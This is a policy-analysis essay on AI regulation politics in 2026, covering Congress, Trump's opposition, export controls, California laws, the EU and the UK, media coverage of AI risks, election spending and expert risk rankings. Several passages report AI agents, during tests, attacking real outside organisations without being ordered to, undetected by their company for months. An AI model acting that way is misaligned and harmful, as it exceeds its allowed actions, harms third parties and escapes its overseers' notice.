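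Congress also had little time. Between 11 September and the election on 3 November, the House planned to meet for only one week and the Senate for three. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to other priorities and didn't expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, during the alarm.

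Cruz had planned a committee session on AI before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. If that was his real reason, the cancellation is direct evidence that work on children's safety can delay work on catastrophic risks. It partly supports the complaint that visible harms crowd out larger ones, although Congress's child safety legislation is mostly about social media, not AI.

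Even a bill with broad support in Congress would have needed Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump called the fears a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the government already had tremendous power over AI companies. Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Some Republicans disagreed with the president's language. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" but still thought regulation should begin with the industry.

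### Export controls and voluntary promises

Trump was right that the government already had some power over AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had used a 2018 export control law to require a licence for the public distribution of an Anthropic model, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The department fully lifted the controls on 30 June.

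In August, a group of senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to real security concerns, but warned that even a justified intervention could do harm if its standards were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) asks the administration what standards it uses to decide that a model is too dangerous, and which laws allow it to restrict one. Export controls can limit who receives a model, but they are poorly suited to making a company test it carefully.

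The administration mostly relied on voluntary measures. An executive order in June called for a framework under which companies could give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. By September the White House had shared an outline with a handful of companies but had not published the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked it to publish them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework.

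Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, the day Semafor reported the standstill in the Senate. That accord was voluntary too. Banks had asked in May what would happen if a company stopped cooperating for financial or political reasons, and the accord doesn't solve that problem.

Some binding rules came from the states. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI safety bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Neither includes the kill switch from the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. If Congress overrides state AI laws, it could weaken rules like these before they have much effect.

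### The position after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, are launching a House caucus on AI safety with Moran, the Republican who wants a kill switch. It would be the first congressional caucus specifically about the safety and security risks of advanced AI.

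Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a joint committee modelled on the one that Congress formed in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. House Democrats had also been preparing a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. Some Democrats might resist that plan because they sit on committees that already oversee parts of AI policy and would have to share their authority.

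Cantwell has published her own framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. These plans show that Democrats intend to keep working on the subject, though they may not agree on what to do. Those who favour a ban on superintelligence may find a testing requirement too weak, and a Senate compromise would still need Republican support to survive a filibuster or a veto.

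Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts that Congress will ever seriously restrict AI companies. He argues that their chief executives help write the rules and fund politicians through political action committees. Massie's suspicion is reasonable, but company support doesn't always produce a law. OpenAI urged congressional offices on 9 September to pass AI safety legislation, but the Senate talks stalled within three weeks.

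### The European Union and Britain

The European Union already had a law that might apply to the incidents, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice covers loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities.

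The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

The Commission may have trouble using these powers. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers the tests in which the incidents happened. If they are right, the EU can penalise a company for selling a dangerous model but not for losing control of it before the sale. The Senate's proposed power to block releases has much the same weakness.

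Britain has put more emphasis on international agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

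Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Putting principles first could help Britain avoid rules that clash with those of other countries, but it would leave Britain waiting for governments such as Trump's, which opposes new rules for US companies.

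### How much has changed

Politicians' public statements have changed most. In early 2026, the analysis of public statements by members of Congress found only about 20 who seemed to take artificial general intelligence seriously. By September, the Senate majority leader was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk, and the president felt the need to deny that the danger was real. Nobody has repeated that analysis, so we can't say how many members have changed their minds. The state reports can't provide a baseline for Congress either, because different people wrote them for different purposes.

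The proposals have also become much stronger. In May, 35 House members asked for better coordination and a voluntary framework. By the autumn, members of Congress were considering compulsory testing, emergency shutdowns, a power to block models and a ban on superintelligence.

The law has changed much less. California has passed two modest laws and the Commission has gained new powers under an Act the EU adopted in 2024, but the US Congress has passed none of the five proposals. The Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic's model lasted 18 days.

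### Whether incidents or experts moved politicians

The timing suggests that politicians responded to events more than to experts' rankings of the dangers. By November 2025, members of the Delphi panel had most often named weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern, and the results came out in June 2026. But neither the two letters of 13 May nor the two that House Democrats sent on 10 August cite a survey of experts. The May letters respond to Mythos, and the August letters respond to the attacks by AI agents.

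Even so, incidents don't fully explain the change. Crane asked about human destruction in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. Banks wrote about loss of control in May, citing the major AI companies' own beliefs about superintelligence. Coxon's resignation was also an expert's warning about the future rather than an incident of that kind, although it was much more newsworthy than a table of risk ratings.

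The Delphi panel could only estimate how likely AI was to cause serious harm without anyone intending it. After July, politicians also knew from the incidents that AI agents could attack outside organisations during a test, and that a leading company could fail to notice for months. They still didn't know how likely a catastrophe was, since none of these attacks came close to one.

### Whether the bills go too far

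Johnson's objection is strongest against the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop much of the work that American companies now do. It is weaker against a requirement to test models or report incidents, because a company can do both without falling far behind. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert quoted by Newsweek, wasn't sure any legal mechanism existed for a federally mandated, industry-wide pause. She expected restraints targeting particular harms, perhaps through product liability and export controls.

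A government with the power to block models could also block safe ones if the tests were unreliable. Suppose companies submit 50 models a year and one is dangerous. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, the government would block, on average, 0.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones a year. About six out of seven blocked models would be safe, which helps to explain why companies want a right to go to court.

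Blocking them could still be worthwhile. If each wrongly blocked model cost the economy $1 billion, the mistakes would cost $4.9 billion a year. The policy would pay for itself if releasing a dangerous model did more than about $6.1 billion of damage on average, about 6% of the $100 billion that the Delphi panel counted as a catastrophe. More accurate tests would lower that threshold, so the dispute over who runs them is partly about how often the government would block the wrong model.

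## Why political attention differs from expert rankings, and whether it should

After AI agents attacked real organisations in 2026, members of Congress took up a danger that experts had rated highly months earlier. Incidents are only one reason political attention differs from expert rankings. Editors choose which dangers to report, some dangers frighten people more than others, companies and safety groups spend money on elections, and Congress can act more easily where it already has a suitable committee or law. Any of these can draw a lot of attention to a danger that isn't especially severe.

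### Which AI dangers the news covers

Most voters have never seen an AI system do serious harm, so they learn about most of the dangers from the news. In 1972 the communication scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued that news coverage influences which issues people consider important. They had interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, and the voters' ranking of issues matched the emphasis in the news almost perfectly. That match could also mean editors were following their readers. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later provided better evidence by adding stories about particular problems to television news programmes. Viewers came to rate those problems as more important.

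*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 12,385 English-language news articles that reported negative effects of AI. The articles were published online between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the US, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The language model GPT-4o summarised each effect and assigned it to one of the AI Risk Repository's seven domains. In every country, the most common domain was either malicious use or socioeconomic and environmental harm. The least common was human–computer interaction, which covers overreliance on AI and loss of human agency and appeared in 9.3% of articles.

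In the US, left- and right-leaning outlets emphasised different dangers. An article could report several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Domain | All US articles | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
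| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Articles under the same label could be about very different concerns. When right-leaning outlets reported misuse, they often meant the use of AI to promote left-wing views or suppress conservative ones, while left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. Very few of the left-leaning articles mentioned biological weapons. A reader could therefore see a lot of news about misuse and almost nothing about the attacks that most worried the Delphi panel. Right-leaning coverage of the safety of AI systems concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning coverage concentrated on unreliable products. Only about 460 of the 7,893 US articles came from right-leaning outlets, so the figures for that group are less certain than the others.

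*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used different categories to classify 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About half (50.6%) reported societal risks, including economic harm (25.3%) and deception or manipulation (18.5%), and 32.9% reported legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of articles and environmental risks in 1.9%. Right-leaning outlets reported existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

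Only 7.2% of articles on AI's harms mentioned existential risk, even though the period included the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. This is evidence against the London survey team's complaint that existential risk was prominent in the media. However, the figure does not account for how prominently outlets placed those articles, and a few front-page stories may influence a minister more than hundreds of short reports.

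The 27-country figures are also fairly rough. GPT-4o's labels agreed poorly with human coders' labels (average F1 score of 0.60 out of 1), so the researchers reported only the six of their 12 categories where the model found at least 70% of the relevant cases. They dropped the category for structure and power. The six-country study had much better agreement (0.90), but it put concentrated power in the same domain as jobs and the environment. So neither study shows how often the news covers power centralization, the panel's second most common concern. Both also left out most paywalled articles.

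News coverage of AI risks from 2022 to 2024 was a poor guide to the politics of AI in 2026. In the 27-country study, environmental risks were covered least often, yet data centres became a major election issue two years later. In the six-country study, the least-covered category was human–computer interaction, and the study period ended in the month when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death. Neither study measured what politicians said, so neither can show whether politicians followed the news or influenced it.

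### Dread, unfamiliarity and identifiable victims

People judge a hazard by more than the number of deaths it causes. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described surveys in which people rated hazards on many characteristics, such as how new they were and whether the people exposed could control them. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the differences between hazards. Dread was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and unfamiliarity was high for those that were new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

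In one of these surveys, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it 20th. The League's members ranked X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them seventh. The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard killed in a year.

Advanced AI is new, hard to observe and largely outside ordinary people's control, so based on Slovic's findings we would expect the public to worry about it more than experts do. The findings also fit the German survey in which the public considered self-driving cars risky and experts considered them fairly safe. But dread doesn't explain why legislators spent so much time on election deepfakes. If dread determined their priorities, engineered viruses and runaway AI would have come first long before 2026.

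The identifiable victim effect may also explain some of the attention to children and chatbots. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people $5 for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

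A legislator who meets the parents of a dead teenager may respond in a similar way, whereas a pandemic that hasn't happened has no identifiable victims. But the experimental evidence is weaker than it once seemed. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found only a small average effect, and when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people, they found none. Small donations from strangers are also a poor guide to how legislators act. Bereaved parents can testify, answer questions and return for the next hearing, which could influence Congress even if people feel no more sympathy for one victim than for many.

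People pay attention to huge, unfamiliar disasters out of dread and to single cases out of sympathy for identifiable victims. Together, these effects could explain almost any pattern of attention after the fact, so a critic who blames one of them should also explain why the other had less influence.

### How events open the way for prepared proposals

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why some problems reach the top of a government's agenda while others wait for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted 247 interviews in the late 1970s with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints or disasters, specialists develop proposals, and the political mood changes with elections and public opinion. Major policy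 change is most likely when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows tend to close quickly, so advocates need a proposal ready.

The Senate talks of September 2026 fit this account quite well. The attack on Hugging Face had drawn attention to a problem, the public was worried, and the negotiators had earlier legislation to build on. The opportunity was also brief, since the talks stalled within the month.

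Kingdon's account also suggests why a proposal may not match the event that made it popular. The Senate negotiators, for instance, discussed a power to block releases after an incident that happened during a test. Advocates often attach a solution they already have to whichever problem is in the news. If they did so here, experts could influence what Congress passes by drafting workable bills before a crisis, as well as by ranking dangers correctly.

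The theory describes past decisions better than it predicts new ones. If the Senate had passed a bill, that would have been a textbook example of a policy window, but its failure to pass one can also be explained by a window that closed too soon. A fairer test would track several dangers, some with prepared bills and some without, and check whether similar incidents led to laws more often when a bill was ready.

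### Election spending by AI companies and safety groups

Companies and advocacy groups can also influence which proposals survive. In the 2026 midterms they did so partly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

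The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that two Democratic operatives started another rival to Leading the Future, the Guardrails Alliance, in June with backing from union members and AI safety researchers.

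Industry money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups that favoured lighter regulation had spent $22 million, according to figures quoted by Fortune (2026). Much of the safety money came from an AI company that would itself have to follow the rules.

More than a quarter of the $79 million went to one primary in New York. One of the candidates, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future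 had accepted the weakened version of the RAISE Act that became law but opposed Bores, who had wanted a stricter one.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that the AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that the groups in favour of faster AI development had struggled to turn their spending into victories.

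These losses are weak evidence about how much influence money buys. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, which suggests that a good year for Democrats mattered more than either side's position on AI. Victories can be just as misleading, because a group can get a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine losses for crypto and AI groups in the first 12 competitive races called, but about two-thirds of the two industries' $250 million came from crypto.

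Spending may also work by frightening candidates it does not target. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the view that the super PACs mainly want to send a message to other candidates about supporting or opposing strict regulation. A count of wins and losses would miss a legislator who drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign.

The two networks mostly disagree about how strict the rules should be and who should write them. Their spending therefore better explains why Congress passes few laws than why politicians discuss deepfakes more than bioweapons. It may have increased attention to AI, since Bores said the campaign against him "really served to elevate the issue".

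### Where committees and laws already exist

Legislators can act most easily on a danger that fits an existing committee or law. Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so legislators can regularly try to add AI proposals about the armed forces to a bill that will almost certainly become law. A proposal on companion chatbots or concentrated wealth usually needs its own bill, time for a vote and enough support to pass.

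The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has a collection of AI laws and policies called AGORA. Its *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examined 147 AI-related measures that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most were parts of defence authorization acts and dealt with national security.

Congress sometimes addressed even AI dangers that affect civilians through defence measures. The defence act for 2021 ordered a study of deceptive online targeting of service members and their families. Another measure required a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI. The defence act for 2025 ordered the National Security Agency to set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center, whose work includes guidance on preventing attacks on AI systems.

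Most of the 147 measures required little of AI companies. The most common approaches were to commission studies, support research or training, evaluate systems, bring people together and develop further guidance. Very few measures set performance requirements for AI systems. Security was the most common risk-related topic, ahead of reliability and safety. ETO found that more measures used approaches such as government support than dealt with risks or harms, and suggests that Congress may have been more interested in using AI than in limiting its downsides.

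The figures fit the idea that existing institutions determine where Congress acts, but they don't prove it. ETO didn't make that argument, and Congress may have passed many defence measures because the armed forces were buying AI. The data also end before the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which shows that a popular bill can pass without being part of the defence act. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to compare failed proposals with those that passed.

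Regulators and prosecutors have a similar advantage when they can apply an old law to a new danger. The Commerce Department restricted an Anthropic model under a 2018 export control law, and state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws. But the easiest law to use may be badly suited to the danger, as the export controls were.

### The case for deferring to experts on severity

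None of the causes above is a good reason for a legislature to treat one danger as more severe than another. A danger doesn't become worse because a newspaper reports it or because it fits into a defence bill. So there is a reasonable case for asking experts how severe each danger is and giving their answers a lot of weight.

Experts know things that voters can't easily find out, such as whether current models could help someone design a pathogen. This matters most for rare disasters. People can learn about voice-cloning fraud from experience because it happens every day, but a country that waits for an engineered pandemic before preparing for one may act too late.

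Events in 2026 also give the Delphi panel weak support. Its most common concern in November 2025 was weapons and cyberattacks, and AI agents then hacked several organisations. The support is weak because that category covers people who deliberately use AI to attack, and nobody had ordered these agents to do so. Even one clear success would not show that the panel's probabilities were accurate.

### The case against deference

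The experts disagree, and an average can hide how much. They differed most over the chance of a catastrophe, where a legislature most needs guidance, so a legislator who defers to experts on misalignment still has to choose which experts to follow.

The panel's makeup is another problem, because its members were volunteers and about 68% of them were men. The scale may also favour some subjects. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social or economic change. If so, cyberattacks might rank above inequality partly because they are easier to picture.

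Specialists can also miss harms that other people notice first. Allaham and colleagues point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using an automated risk system. Investigative journalists helped expose this. Parents who have to repay tens of thousands of euros also know things about the system that its designers may not know.

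The most basic objection is that a severity ranking includes value judgments. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would be equivalent to "systematic voter suppression". The panel's scale required such a comparison, and put voter suppression at the same level as 1 to 99 casualties. Someone could think a stolen election is far worse than that without making a technical mistake.

Two experts could agree on how likely two dangers are and still rank them in opposite orders, because they disagree about how bad each outcome would be. For example, one danger might have a 10% chance of killing a million people, and another a 20% chance of ending free elections in a large country. The first has an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. An expert who thinks losing free elections is as bad as 200,000 deaths would count the second danger as 40,000 deaths and rank it lower. An expert who thinks it is as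 bad as a million deaths would count it as 200,000 and rank it higher. Comparing deaths with lost jobs raises the same problem, and knowing how AI models work doesn't help to solve it.

Slovic similarly concluded from his surveys that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes to risk. People who object to a hazard because they never agreed to it, or because someone else gets the benefits, have a reason that a count of yearly deaths leaves out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has replied that many public fears come from factual mistakes, and that a government that acts on them may save fewer lives with the same money.

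Slovic and Sunstein can both be right about different parts of the decision. If voters wrongly believe that self-driving cars crash more often than human drivers, a legislature should use the accurate figures. But if voters know the figures and still want a person to be responsible for each car, a democracy can act on that preference. Legislators should therefore defer to experts mainly on what could happen and how likely it is, and decide openly how much weight to give to deaths, rights and jobs. In practice, judgments about risk and about values are hard to separate, because experts' own values affect which dangers they study.

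### Why the gravest danger need not come first

A legislature would need more than a ranking of severity, even a perfect one, to decide what to do first. A law is worth passing for the harm it prevents, so a very grave danger that nobody can reduce may deserve less effort than a smaller one with a good remedy. Emergency room doctors make the same distinction when they treat a patient they can save before one they can't.

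Experts in the Delphi study estimated the chance of a catastrophe with and without extra safeguards, which gives some idea of how much harm action might prevent.

| Danger | Business as usual | With safeguards | Percentage points removed | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
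| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | About 10 | 58% |

A legislature with time for only one bill may do more good by addressing the less likely of two catastrophes. Power centralization has a higher chance of catastrophe than competitive dynamics, but safeguards reduce its risk by 7 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for competitive dynamics. If either catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, a bill on competitive dynamics would prevent an expected $9.6 billion of damage, and a bill on power centralization would prevent $7 billion.

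The cost of each bill could reverse that choice. If safeguards against racing cost $8 billion and safeguards against concentrated power cost $2 billion, the net benefits would be $1.6 billion and $5 billion. If concentrated power would also do twice as much damage as a race, the bill against it would prevent an expected $14 billion in damage and would be the better choice even before counting costs. These costs and damages are invented, because the study's questions to experts did not cover them.

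Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the drop between the scenarios as a measure of tractability, or how easily people can reduce a danger. They offer three possible explanations for the larger drops but can't tell from the study which ones apply. Experts may think that safeguards work better against some dangers. Safeguards against some dangers may already be under way, in which case a new law might add less than the drop suggests. And a risk that starts high has further to fall. If safeguards removed 40% of every risk, a 20% chance would drop by 8 points and a 10% chance by only 4, although both dangers were equally easy to reduce.

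Competitive dynamics fell further than power centralization despite starting slightly lower, so a higher starting point can't explain the larger drop. This is some reason to think the experts saw racing as easier to curb. But partly different groups of experts rated the two dangers, and they may have pictured different safeguards. The confidence interval for power centralization is also much wider than the gap between the two drops.

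The drops, like the probabilities, can't be added together. A law that slowed the race might give companies time to find dangerous capabilities before release, so it could reduce several of the risks in the table.

A small drop doesn't mean a legislature should give up on a danger. The experts judged only pragmatic safeguards, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that dangers these safeguards don't reduce much may call for other measures, such as restrictions on deployment, a moratorium, or help for society to adapt. An 11% chance of catastrophe from power centralization could be a reason for stronger measures, or for putting the effort elsewhere if those measures would do too much damage. The researchers propose another Delphi study to compare how well different safeguards work, which would help with that choice more than a new ranking of dangers would.

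Timing can also change the order in which dangers should be addressed. If a few companies are gaining political influence that will make them harder to regulate, passing a modest law now may prevent more harm than waiting five years for a strict one that could no longer pass. A cheap measure against a smaller harm can also go first because it is ready. Requiring chatbots to direct suicidal children to a person who can help takes little money and no new research, and a legislature that passes such a rule quickly has most of its time left for the dangers experts rank highest.
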